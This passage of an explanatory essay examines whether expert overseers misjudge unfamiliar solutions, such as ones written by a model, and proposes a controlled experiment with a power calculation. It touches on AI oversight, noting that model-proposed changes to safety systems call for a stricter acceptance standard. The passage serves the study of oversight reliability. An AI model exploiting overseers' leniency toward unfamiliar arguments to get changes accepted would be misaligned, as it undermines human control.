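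Asking overseers to be open-minded could improve their judgment if it led them to check more carefully. Luchins's warning probably worked this way, because anyone who looked again could confirm the short formula with simple arithmetic. An overseer reading a long, unfamiliar argument may have no such easy check, and may give it the benefit of the doubt instead.

The value of being more lenient also depends on how many of the solutions are correct. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) makes the same point about journals, where the usefulness of review depends partly on the share of submissions that deserve publication. If 80 of the 100 solutions in the example were correct, the open-minded overseer would accept 64 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones, while the cautious overseer would accept 48 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones.

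If a red team accepts a false report of a weakness, engineers lose some time investigating it, but if the team rejects a true report, the weakness stays in place. When a model proposes a change to a safety system, wrongly accepting the change may be much worse than wrongly rejecting it. Overseers may therefore need a stricter standard for accepting proposed changes than for accepting reports of weaknesses.

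### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would have experts judge both correct and incorrect solutions, with familiar and unfamiliar methods in each group. Researchers could start with problems that have two valid solutions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and create the incorrect versions by planting a comparable error in each. Each expert would see only one version per problem and have the same amount of time to judge each solution. All the solutions would be similar in length and style, and the experts would not be told whether a person or a model wrote them.

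The main difficulty in testing this is that an unfamiliar method may also be harder. Recruiting experts from two specialities would help, because a method familiar to one group could be unfamiliar to the other. Both groups would judge the same texts and differ only in their familiarity with the method. After the experiment, a short test should confirm that the experts can follow the unfamiliar method, since rejecting an argument they can't understand isn't fixation.

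Different explanations predict different patterns of error. The table compares unfamiliar solutions with familiar ones.

| Explanation | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are biased against unfamiliar methods | More rejections | More rejections |
| Unfamiliar methods are harder to check | More rejections | More acceptances |
| Unfamiliar methods impress experts | More acceptances | More acceptances |

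An experiment that included only correct solutions could not distinguish bias from difficulty, because either would lead experts to reject more unfamiliar solutions. Unfamiliar solutions also take longer to read, so equal time limits make them harder to check. Giving some experts twice as long would show whether the extra errors disappear.

An experiment would need about 290 judgments of each of the four kinds, or 1,160 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the acceptance of correct solutions. If each expert judged 12 solutions and spent 20 minutes on each, this would take about 100 experts working four hours each. The number of experts needed would be somewhat higher because judgments by the same person aren't independent. Recruiting that many people is realistic, since *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 354 people evaluated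 101 solutions to a NASA robotics challenge.

Two additions would make the results more useful for oversight. Some experts could solve each problem themselves before judging the solution. The chess results suggest that this might make an unfamiliar method harder to appreciate. Other experts could be told to keep an open mind. If they accepted more correct solutions and no more wrong ones, the instruction would be worth using. If they accepted more of both and d′ stayed the same, the instruction would only have made them more lenient.
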